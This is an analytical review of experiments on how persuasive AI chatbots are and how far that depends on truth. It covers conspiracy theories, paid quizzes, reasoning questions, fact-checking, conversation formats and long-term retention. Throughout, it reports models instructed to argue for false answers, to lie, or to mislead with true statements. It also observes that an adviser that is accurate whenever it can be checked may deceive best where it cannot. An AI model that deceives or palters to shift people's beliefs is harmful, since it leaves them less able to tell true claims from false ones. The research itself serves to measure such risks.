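That is roughly two thirds of the 11.9-point rise in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues describe a 67% reduction in effectiveness among these conversations, but their averages suggest that 67% is the share that remained. In a stricter comparison, limited to theories the model would argue both for and against, arguing against the theory still worked better, by 3.2 points. So the instruction did create a truth advantage, but about half of the 6.4-point gap in the overall averages seems to come from the model refusing or switching sides.

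An 8-point rise is still large for a chatbot whose claims were mostly true. An automated fact-checker gave the claims in this experiment an average accuracy score of 90 out of 100 when the AI argued for a theory and 91 when it argued against. In the second experiment, the scores were 77 and 89. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, and combine true claims to imply a false conclusion. In an invented example, a chatbot could say that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, that aircraft leave visible trails, and that some scientists want to spray particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet. These statements are all true, but together they could easily make a reader more suspicious of the trails.

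In the experiments that allowed lying, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second. The researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, so these conversations may have covered theories that were easier to support with real evidence. Even so, removing false statements seems unlikely to remove most of the effect.

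Models may palter, or mislead with true statements, mainly when they aren't allowed to lie, because a model that can make up facts has little need for true but misleading ones. Jones and colleagues looked for misleading statements in 3,563 conversations about reasoning questions, in which the assistants were allowed to give false information. Persuaders used misleading statements without also making false ones in only 51 of these conversations (1.4%).

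### Quizzes with right answers

Quiz answers can be checked, so researchers who use them don't need a proxy for falsehood. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some participants worked alone, and others discussed each question with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who could earn a bonus for persuading them. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

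| Persuader and aim | Correct answers | Difference from working alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for right answers and fell by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones, compared with people who worked alone. The follow-up replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human persuaders, so comparisons between DeepSeek and humans are less reliable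 than those between Claude and humans.

Whether Claude had a truth advantage depends on how we calculate it. Liu and colleagues report compliance rates, meaning how often people gave the answer that the persuader argued for. These were 88.6% when Claude argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, which looks like an enormous truth advantage. But most people would have chosen the right answer without any help, and compliance gives the persuader credit for all of them. (The figure for right answers also ought to equal the 82.4% accuracy rate, since following an honest persuader means answering correctly, so the compliance rates need some caution.)

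Comparing each group with the people who worked alone removes that problem, and the truth advantage disappears. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. But this comparison favors deception, because people working alone got about 70% of the answers right, which left a deceptive persuader 70 answers in every 100 to make wrong and an honest one only 30 to correct. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and made wrong about 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2).

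The 15-point loss of accuracy is the relevant figure for assessing harm, and it is bad news. The shares are better for judging whether people are harder to talk out of a true belief than a false one. They suggest that true beliefs are harder to change, but they don't account for confidence, and people who know the right answer may hold it more confidently.

### When people resist false claims

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and made them hard enough that people did no better than chance on average. Participants answered all of them and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and psychology students. The fourth used GPT-5 and paid online participants, and added human advisers.

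The experiments also varied how accurate the adviser had been earlier in the session. To study the effect of truth separately, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and the truth of its position was unrelated to its earlier accuracy. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

Almost all of that advantage came from confident people. According to the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was right, the more confident ones were much harder to persuade. The AI's predicted success rate with them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for people whose first answer was wrong.

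One plausible explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something that helps them spot a bad argument, while people who are confident and wrong may have only a strong feeling and change their minds when they hear a good explanation. Jones and colleagues did this analysis after their planned tests gave mixed results, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it fits the conspiracy experiments, where all the participants were unsure and GPT-4o had no clear truth advantage until the researchers told it to be accurate.

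In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose questions that people had answered confidently and planned the comparison in advance. Human advisers persuaded people of true answers 65% of the time and false answers 33% of the time. The AI persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false answers 63% of the time, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that AI depends less on the truth than people do, because the gap between the humans' advantage with true answers (32 percentage points) and the AI's (15 points) could also be due to chance.

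Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for false answers they had rejected in the first round, succeeding 26% of the time. They succeeded 43% of the time when they had given the false answer themselves.

A small part of the AI's truth advantage arose because it sometimes stopped defending false answers. It conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Nearly half of the concessions came from a single question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half of its day-ten size on day five, when the right answer is day nine, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations.

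Excluding the 12 conversations with concessions from the pooled data reduced the truth advantage to borderline statistical significance and slightly strengthened its link with confidence. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment's 702 AI conversations, although the researchers had removed the sourdough question by then. If newer models are better at holding an assigned position, the protection that concessions provide may shrink.

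### Confidence, answers and discernment

Results can depend heavily on the choice of outcome measure. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last conversation was about a question on which the participant had low confidence. The AI always disagreed with the participant, and was right about half of the time. Afterwards, people gave the AI's answer 79% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. A researcher who measured only accuracy could miss that most people had changed their answer and become far more certain.

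Counting how many participants change their answer has the same weaknesses as counting how many change sides on a policy. Some people switch by chance. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that someone with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, which is 40% at 20% confidence. The count also misses people who become much less sure but keep the same answer, such as a participant whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 55%.

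A confidence scale picks up shifts in belief, but a rise doesn't always mean that someone has come to accept the claim. If a participant's rating of a conspiracy theory goes from 45 to 58, they have moved towards a falsehood but may still be mostly undecided.

Neither measure shows whether people have lost discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, or have just become more willing to believe everything. Signal detection theory separates the two by using both the share of true claims that people accept (*H*, for "hits") and the share of false claims that they accept (*F*, for "false alarms").

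The theory assumes that each claim produces some feeling of plausibility, that these feelings follow a bell curve, and that people accept any claim above some threshold. The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, −0.52 for 30% and 1.04 for 85%. Discernment and the threshold are then:

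*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

A higher *d′* means better discernment. A negative *c* means people lean towards accepting claims, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them. This *c* is unrelated to the confidence rating above. Suppose people judge 100 true and 100 false claims, first on their own and then after using one of two chatbots.

| Invented results | On their own | After chatbot A | After chatbot B |
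|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (*H*) | 70% | 85% | 50% |
| False claims accepted (*F*) | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| *H* minus *F* | 40 points | 35 points | 0 points |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |

Both chatbots raise belief in false claims by 20 points, so they would look equally harmful in an experiment that used only false claims. But people who used chatbot A can still tell true from false about as well as before, and have only become more willing to believe claims in general. People who used chatbot B accept no more claims in total than they did at the start, but they now tell true from false no better than chance. Asking everyone to be more sceptical could undo much of the damage from A. It would do little for users of B, who need to know which claims are wrong, because they would reject more true claims along with the false ones.

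Subtracting *F* from *H* gives a slightly different result for A, a loss of 5 points. The two methods differ because *d′* is based on the bell curve, where the same shift in the threshold changes a percentage by less near the ends of the scale.

The quiz and the reasoning questions avoid the problem of a general rise in belief, because accepting one answer means rejecting the other. When an AI arguing for wrong answers lowers accuracy in such an experiment, people have become worse at picking out the truth. The conspiracy experiments can't separate this as cleanly from a general rise in belief, because each person discussed one theory and there was no matching set of true claims. Belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also rose after the AI promoted one and fell after it argued against one. A shift in people's general readiness to believe such theories would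 produce this pattern.

An older experiment was better suited to the question because it used both true and false statements. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true or false, and they could revise their rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than those in the other experiments. The researchers generated several honest and several deceptive explanations for each statement and kept only the best, so the explanations were not typical of GPT-3.

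Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. A wrong verdict with an explanation raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. The explanations therefore made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, rather than more likely to believe headlines in general. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. However, explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, so people were responding at least partly to the content.

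As in the paid quiz, some of the apparent strength of deception may come from a ceiling effect. If someone already rates a true headline at 4.5 out of 5, their rating can fall much further when the AI denies the headline than it can rise when the AI confirms it.

The study's results also depend on each statement being correctly labelled true or false, and an example printed in the paper is mislabelled. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true. The "deceptive" explanation says that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone this explanation convinced had learned something true but would be scored as wrong. One mislabelled item wouldn't change the overall result much.

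### Fact-checking the persuader

Researchers who study opinions can check whether a persuader's claims are true, even though they can't mark participants' final answers as true or false. In the 2026 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each message and check them with a web search. They then compared 13 groups of conversations, such as those with each AI model and each type of human persuader. The average number of checkable claims in a group's conversations predicted its average persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, meaning that a fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in that effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, with an R² of 0.75.

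Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. The result fits that idea, but with only 13 data points, a few unusual groups could change it a lot. The two counts also overlap, because the total includes every accurate claim. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that adding a false claim to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive.

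Better evidence comes from the AI that lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. Its conversations contained about 12 claims on average instead of about 37. The limit was randomly assigned, but it changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims. When the researchers included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. They did not establish why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

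Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with a sense of being lied to (r = 0.05), and they were as strongly linked as accurate claims to the feeling of having learned a lot. This is not surprising, because people can't easily check a statistic during a 14-minute chat about policy. Asking users whether a chatbot seems honest is therefore not a good way to find out whether it is.

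In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than human persuaders did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its advantage. But in the 2026 UK study, AI models used fewer such words than humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce AI's lead. Perhaps a confident tone matters more when someone is choosing between two answers to a trivia question than when they are thinking about a policy. The quiz experiment also used an older model, and its researchers counted the words without looking at how the model used them.

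In the 2025 UK study, the training methods and instructions that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. But telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. False claims may therefore have been largely a by-product of getting models to include as many facts as possible, rather than the reason people changed their minds.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where instructing the AI to be truthful made it much less persuasive. The amount of true material available may explain the difference. A model arguing about housing policy can find plenty of real evidence for either side, so it gains little from making things up, while a model arguing that the moon landings were faked soon runs out of true things to say. If this is right, opinion experiments will underestimate how much lying helps an AI defend a plainly false claim. Nobody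 has tested this explanation directly, for instance by giving the same model the same truthfulness instruction on both kinds of topic.

### How reliable are automated fact-checkers?

These conversations contained too many claims for people to check by hand. Costello and colleagues alone had 95,705. They used one language model, GPT-4, to split each message into separate claims, and another, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, to score each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). They cite earlier work in which this method agreed well with human fact-checkers.

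Occasional random mistakes by a fact-checker matter less for comparisons than for absolute figures. Suppose that 10% of one chatbot's claims and 20% of another's are false, and that the fact-checker gets one claim in ten wrong, whatever the claim is. The fact-checker will report that 18% and 26% of the claims are false. Both figures are too high, but the second chatbot still looks less accurate, and the gap shrinks only from 10 percentage points to 8.

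Fact-checking errors are more serious when they affect one side more than the other. A system that relies on web searches may confirm claims that agree with mainstream sources more easily than obscure but true ones, and arguments against conspiracy theories mostly use mainstream claims. For example, a fact-checker might miss 10% of the false claims on both sides, but wrongly reject 20% of the true claims for a theory and only 10% of the true claims against it. If 10% of the claims on each side were actually false, it would report false-claim rates of 27% for the theory and 18% against it. This kind of error could explain part of the accuracy gap in the first two conspiracy experiments, although their chatbot also had permission to lie.

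Fact-checking errors may also explain some of the difference between the R² values of 0.89 for all claims and 0.75 for accurate claims. Judging claims is harder than counting them, so the count of accurate claims has an extra source of error, and a measure with more error usually predicts less well. Averaging over at least 179 conversations per group would even out random mistakes, but not a tendency to misjudge a particular model's style of claim.

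A more basic limitation of checking claims one at a time is that it misses paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. The truthful GPT-4o scored 90 out of 100 and still raised belief in conspiracy theories. Catching this would require judging the overall impression a message leaves, which people also find hard. When two of the researchers working with Jones coded the same conversations for misleading statements, their agreement was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on most of the other categories. A language model coding the same conversations for misleading statements agreed with the human coders about as poorly as they agreed with each other.

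An argument for a true conclusion can also contain false claims. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made false statements in 4.8% of the conversations in which it argued for the right answer. Nearly half of these were about whether the earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The model repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is around 0.04 mm. This error would lower the AI's score on a claim-by-claim accuracy measure, even though anyone it persuaded ended up with a true belief.

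## Single messages, conversations and repeated conversations

A persuader who writes a single message has to guess what the reader doubts. Someone writing a leaflet in favour of nuclear power might explain that the reactors are safe, when the reader's objection is to the cost. In a conversation, the reader can raise the cost and the persuader can address that instead of safety. Over several conversations, people also learn how reliable the persuader is. The better an assistant's advice was last week, the less argument it may need to convince them this week.

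Most of the experiments described so far used one conversation with an unfamiliar partner, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of a social media post or of an assistant that somebody uses every day.

### Reading a message or having a conversation

The 2025 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared single messages with conversations. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of chatting. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than its message did, a 41% larger shift. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

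If the conversation's gain of 2.94 points over the message is 41% of the message's effect, the message moved opinions by 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points. The conversation therefore moved them by about 7.2 + 2.94 ≈ 10.1 points.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from conversation (pp) | 2.94 | 3.60 |
| Gain as a share of the message's effect | 41% | 52% |
| Implied effect of the message (pp) | 7.2 | 6.9 |
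| Implied effect of the conversation (pp) | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Message's effect as a share of the conversation's | 71% | 66% |

The result for GPT-4.5 agrees with the researchers' separate estimate of its conversational effect, which was 10.51 points relative to the control group.

So a message that takes about a minute to read had at least two thirds of the effect of the study's conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. This may be because people who change their minds tend to do so early. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief again after each message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, about half barely changed their ratings. The rest shifted a lot early and then drifted part of the way back. The average final shifts appear to correspond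 to about 4 points in the first group and 44 in the second, on a 0 to 100 scale.

A researcher with only the first and last ratings would miss the drift back, and might have found a larger effect by ending the conversation sooner. But the grouping method divides people into clusters whether or not they fall into distinct types, so people may instead vary along a continuous range. Asking for a rating after every message could also change how people respond to the next one.

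Conversation doesn't always have a detectable advantage. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Some read a single message from GPT-4.1, and others talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to help people find their own reasons to get tested. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material. Compared with a control group that read a short story, the message raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points out of 100, and the chatbot raised it by 13.8. Chatbot users spent an average of three minutes longer than people who read the message.

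This result is compatible with the UK finding, because the 90% confidence interval for the chatbot's advantage ran from −3.1 to 4.8 points, which includes gains as large as those in the UK study. For colonoscopy, the interval ran only from −4.5 to 1.9. However, people's intentions to have a colonoscopy changed much less overall, so even a 50% improvement would add few points.

The two studies also differed in ways that could matter. Readers in the health trial spent about three and a half minutes with their message, so the time spent on the two formats probably differed less than in the UK study. Someone who has never got round to a screening test may also need information and encouragement more than replies to objections. Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a three-minute chatbot conversation about the HPV vaccine did no better than reading a factsheet for three minutes.

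### What a conversation adds

A chatbot that talks for nine minutes can answer objections, but it can also give more information than a 200-word message. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers would have to give people the same information in both formats.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants rated the chatbot experience highest, and it increased how important they thought the topic was. Conversation therefore seems to have some effect beyond the facts it presents, although the formats may also have differed in wording and in how long people spent on them.

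In the same study, people who played the game said they had learned less than those who read the essay, but they scored higher on a quiz a day later. This is a reason not to compare formats by asking people how much they learned.

The 2025 UK study allows a rough estimate of how much extra information might contribute to the advantage of conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, it would take about 10 extra claims to explain the advantage for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4.5. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, but fewer than 10 with the other instructions. Most conversations used the other instructions, so extra claims probably explain only part of the gain. The estimate assumes that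 every claim adds the same amount, which may not be true.

### Limiting the AI's length and speed

In the 2026 UK study, AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it reply at roughly human length and speed. Its replies then averaged 55 words and took an average of 92 seconds to arrive.

Language models don't keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target in each model's instructions every day:

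*next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)*

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. Suppose *E* is 50 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations. The next target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring the final average down to 50. This matched the AI's average message length to the debaters', but individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

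The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from about 13.8 to 9.6. The number of turns hardly changed (6.4 instead of 6.5), so people had about as many chances to raise objections. But based on the averages, the AI wrote around 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900 and made about a third as many checkable claims.

Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that the volume of information mattered. When the AI was limited, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by between 6 and 7 points. Participants rated the limited AI 7.5 points more humanlike, so seeming human didn't make up for the lost information.

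But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Even after coaching, the debaters made between 4 and 5 claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better. Given the margin of error, the AI could still have been up to 1.6 points more persuasive, so the number of claims may still matter, but the debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim. A statistical model that included the limited AI estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, although that difference could be due to chance.

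Because the researchers limited length and speed together, they can't say which limit made the AI less persuasive. With a 92-second wait for each reply, a typical conversation included almost ten minutes of waiting. People could have used that time to think of objections or could have lost interest. Either might make the AI less persuasive even if its messages were as long and full of facts as before. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think critically about its claims.

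An experiment could separate the effects of length and speed by adding an AI that writes short replies immediately and another that writes long replies slowly. If the fast, short version lost about 4 points and the slow, long one lost nothing, length would be responsible. To separate the effect of the number of claims from that of length, researchers could also have an AI write replies of the usual length with only a third as many claims. The answer would matter to anyone trying to make chatbots less persuasive, because limiting message length might do nothing if speed is the cause.

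### A bare answer or an argument

Jones and colleagues also compared a static format with conversation in their third experiment on reasoning questions. Some of the 420 students talked with GPT-4.5 about each question, while others saw a one-line hint that named one answer as correct without giving reasons. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI always recommended the wrong answer to it.

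Jones and colleagues report that students switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. This 25-point gap is much larger than the one in the UK study, but the hint, unlike the UK message, contained no arguments. The gap therefore combines the effect of hearing any arguments with the effect of being able to discuss them.

Conversation also seems to have helped students notice when the AI was wrong. On the earlier questions, among students who got no feedback, the AI persuaded students in conversation 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Hints persuaded them 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. A false answer may be harder to defend when somebody asks questions about it. The researchers didn't plan this analysis, and each student's adviser was either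 right on all of the earlier questions or wrong on all of them, so the result needs replicating.

If this finding holds up, static messages and conversations pose different risks. Conversation is more persuasive overall, so it can spread more false beliefs, but it also gives people a better chance of telling false claims from true ones.

### How a track record changes persuasion

The same experiment shows what can happen when people consult an adviser repeatedly. Before the last question, each student had consulted the adviser about four others. The adviser had been either right on all four (helpful) or wrong on all four (unhelpful). Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often students who had conversations accepted the adviser's false answer to the last question.

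| Adviser's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

When students received feedback, they relied on the adviser that had earned their trust. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on their reliance, and the 10-point gap in favour of the unhelpful adviser could easily be due to chance.

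Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong but made them more vulnerable to one that was right until the last question. A system that gives accurate advice whenever people can check it may therefore be especially effective at deceiving them when they can't.

In the second experiment, students received no feedback but still correctly judged that the helpful adviser had made fewer incorrect statements than the unhelpful one. Yet on the last question, the helpful adviser persuaded them 90% of the time and the unhelpful one 89%. Knowing that an adviser made mistakes was apparently not enough to make people stop following it.

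People also had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, where students did get feedback, those with the unhelpful adviser rated honest mistakes and deliberate misleading about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the model was following instructions to argue for false answers. Someone who attributes such errors to ignorance might keep trusting the system on subjects it seems to know well.

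Trust can develop without anything like a relationship. When students received feedback, they followed the false hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if earlier hints had been wrong. People may learn that a source tends to be right, as they would with a weather forecast. The researchers found no clear evidence that conversation made a track record matter more, although one secondary measure showed a borderline effect in that direction.

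A record of correct answers helped human advisers much less than it helped AI. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 90% of the time on the last question, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often didn't know the subject well, and Jones and colleagues suggest that the advisers' weak explanations may have undone the benefit of having been right.

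### What one session misses

A study in which people meet a persuader only once could underestimate persuasion, because the persuader has no chance to earn their trust, or overestimate it, because they have no chance to find out that the persuader is unreliable.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and mainly falls from there. In the fourth experiment, the AI won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers, so it had little room to improve. In the first experiment, the success rate of an AI that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over four questions as students learned how they had done. A study with only one question would not have detected this fall.

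But the third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. When the AI tried to talk students out of answers they were sure of, feedback showing that it had been helpful raised its success rate from 38% to 67%. An exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment found a smaller rise, from 74% at the first meeting to 90% after four correct answers. People who are unsure may trust an AI enough from the start to be persuaded, while confident people may need evidence that it has been right before.

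The AI's behavior can change over a session too. When it had to defend a false answer, it gave up in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. This may be because models follow their instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. But length may not explain the whole increase, because the answer to the last question in the third experiment was also unusually hard to argue for.

None of this shows what happens when an AI returns to the same subject repeatedly. Participants in the 2026 UK study could have several conversations, but these were generally about different policies. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase an effect.

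### What each format can stand for

A single-message experiment is a reasonable model of a leaflet, an email or a post that somebody reads. Outside an experiment, many people won't read it, but even fewer may be willing to talk with a chatbot about politics for 14 minutes, the median length in the 2026 UK study. By the 2025 figures, the message will change opinion more in total if fewer than about two thirds as many people have the conversation as read the message. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that using larger models may increase the persuasiveness of conversations more than that of single messages, so a trend in one format can't be assumed to hold in the other.

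A single conversation resembles a voter's text exchange with a campaign's chatbot, or a customer's first question to a shopping assistant. A single-conversation study is better evidence about what happens once someone has agreed to talk than about how many people would agree. It also represents a chatbot that someone uses once better than an assistant they already rely on.

Long use of an assistant is harder to study this way. The closest case in these experiments is probably the helpful adviser with feedback. It resembles the situation of an engineer who has often seen an assistant's code run correctly and then asks it whether the code is safe to release, which is harder to check. The 67% figure suggests that this situation is dangerous, but it comes from students who had five short chats in one session with no money at stake. Months of use could make people trust an assistant much more,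 or give them time to discover its mistakes.

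## Follow-up surveys weeks and months later

A voter who talks with a campaign's chatbot in September may not cast a vote until November. Almost all the results described so far come from ratings given within minutes of a conversation, so they can't show how much of the effect would be left by then. To measure that, researchers have to contact the same people again and repeat the questions. Results from these follow-ups range from no detectable fading after two months to a loss of about six sevenths of the effect after most of a year.

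### How to calculate retention

Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect:

*retention = (P₂ − C₂) ÷ (P₁ − C₁)*

P is the average rating in the persuaded group and C is the average in the control group, both adjusted for people's starting opinions. 1 marks the survey right after the conversation, and 2 marks the follow-up. If the persuaded group was 10 points above the control group at first and 4 points above it a month later, retention is 40%.

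To calculate how much of an effect lasts, researchers should compare the immediate and later effects in the same people. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 people take part and the immediate effect is 10 points, but only 600 of them answer the follow-up a month later. Among those 600, the immediate effect was 8 points and the later effect is 4, so half of it remains. Dividing 4 by the full sample's 10 would give 40%, which overstates the fading because the people who dropped out were easier to persuade.

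Even the correct figure of 50% leaves out the 400 people who didn't return. Since the immediate effect averaged 10 points across the whole sample, it must have averaged 13 points among them. If they all went back to their old opinions, only 24% of the effect survived across the whole sample. Researchers can try to correct for this by giving extra weight to people who returned but resemble those who didn't, for instance in age or starting opinion. This works only if people who match on these traits also changed their minds in similar ways.

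If more people return from one group than from the other, the groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers can then calculate the lowest and highest effects consistent with the difference in return rates, which economists call Lee bounds. Suppose each group starts with ten people, and eight return from the persuaded group but only seven from the control group. The method assumes that one of the eight came back only because of the conversation. Researchers don't know which one, so they calculate the effect once without the highest rating and once without the lowest. If the eight ratings are 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70 and 90, their average is 55. With a control average of 48, the effect is 7 points. Without the person at 90 it is 2 points, and without the person at 30 it is 10.6. Apart from chance variation, the effect among people who would have returned either way lies between 2 and 10.6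 points.

Lee bounds account only for the difference in return rates between the groups. If 60% of each group returned for the follow-up, the lower and upper bounds would be identical, even though 40% of the participants were missing.

### Political opinions after one month and after ten

In their 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The share of the immediate effect that remained was 36% in the first set of conversations, which covered ten issues, and 42% in the second, which covered many more. The immediate effect was about 10 points, so around 4 points were probably left. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, and the similar figures suggest that the finding doesn't depend on a few unusual topics.

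A study of American voters found a smaller effect, but a similar share of it lasted. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 people took part in conversations lasting about six minutes, and that those who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved between 2 and 4 points towards that candidate on average. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, roughly one third of the effect remained a month later.

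One third of an effect that small is about 1 point out of 100. People presumably had firmer opinions about Trump than about most of the policies in the UK study, which would explain the smaller immediate effect. I find it more surprising that nearly the same share of the effect lasted. But that share is imprecise because the immediate effect was so small. An error of half a point at follow-up would change it from a third to a half or a sixth.

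The longest follow-up came in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their comparison of AI and human persuaders to answer the questions again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people responded, about 69% of the original participants. Half of them had held their conversations at least ten months earlier, and the shortest gap was five months.

| | Right after (pp) | 5 to 10 months later (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
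|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Both columns of effects come from the same conversations, so the retention rates don't mix different sets of people. People who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a human, and AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for uneven dropout. The researchers did not register the follow-up in advance, which can leave room to choose a flattering analysis, but they had less room than usual because they used the same statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

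The retention rates are much less certain than the effects they come from. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, AI's retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the human persuaders' could be anywhere from 0% to 26%. The follow-up shows that some of AI's effect lasted and that AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive, but it doesn't show that opinions changed by an AI last longer than those changed by a person.

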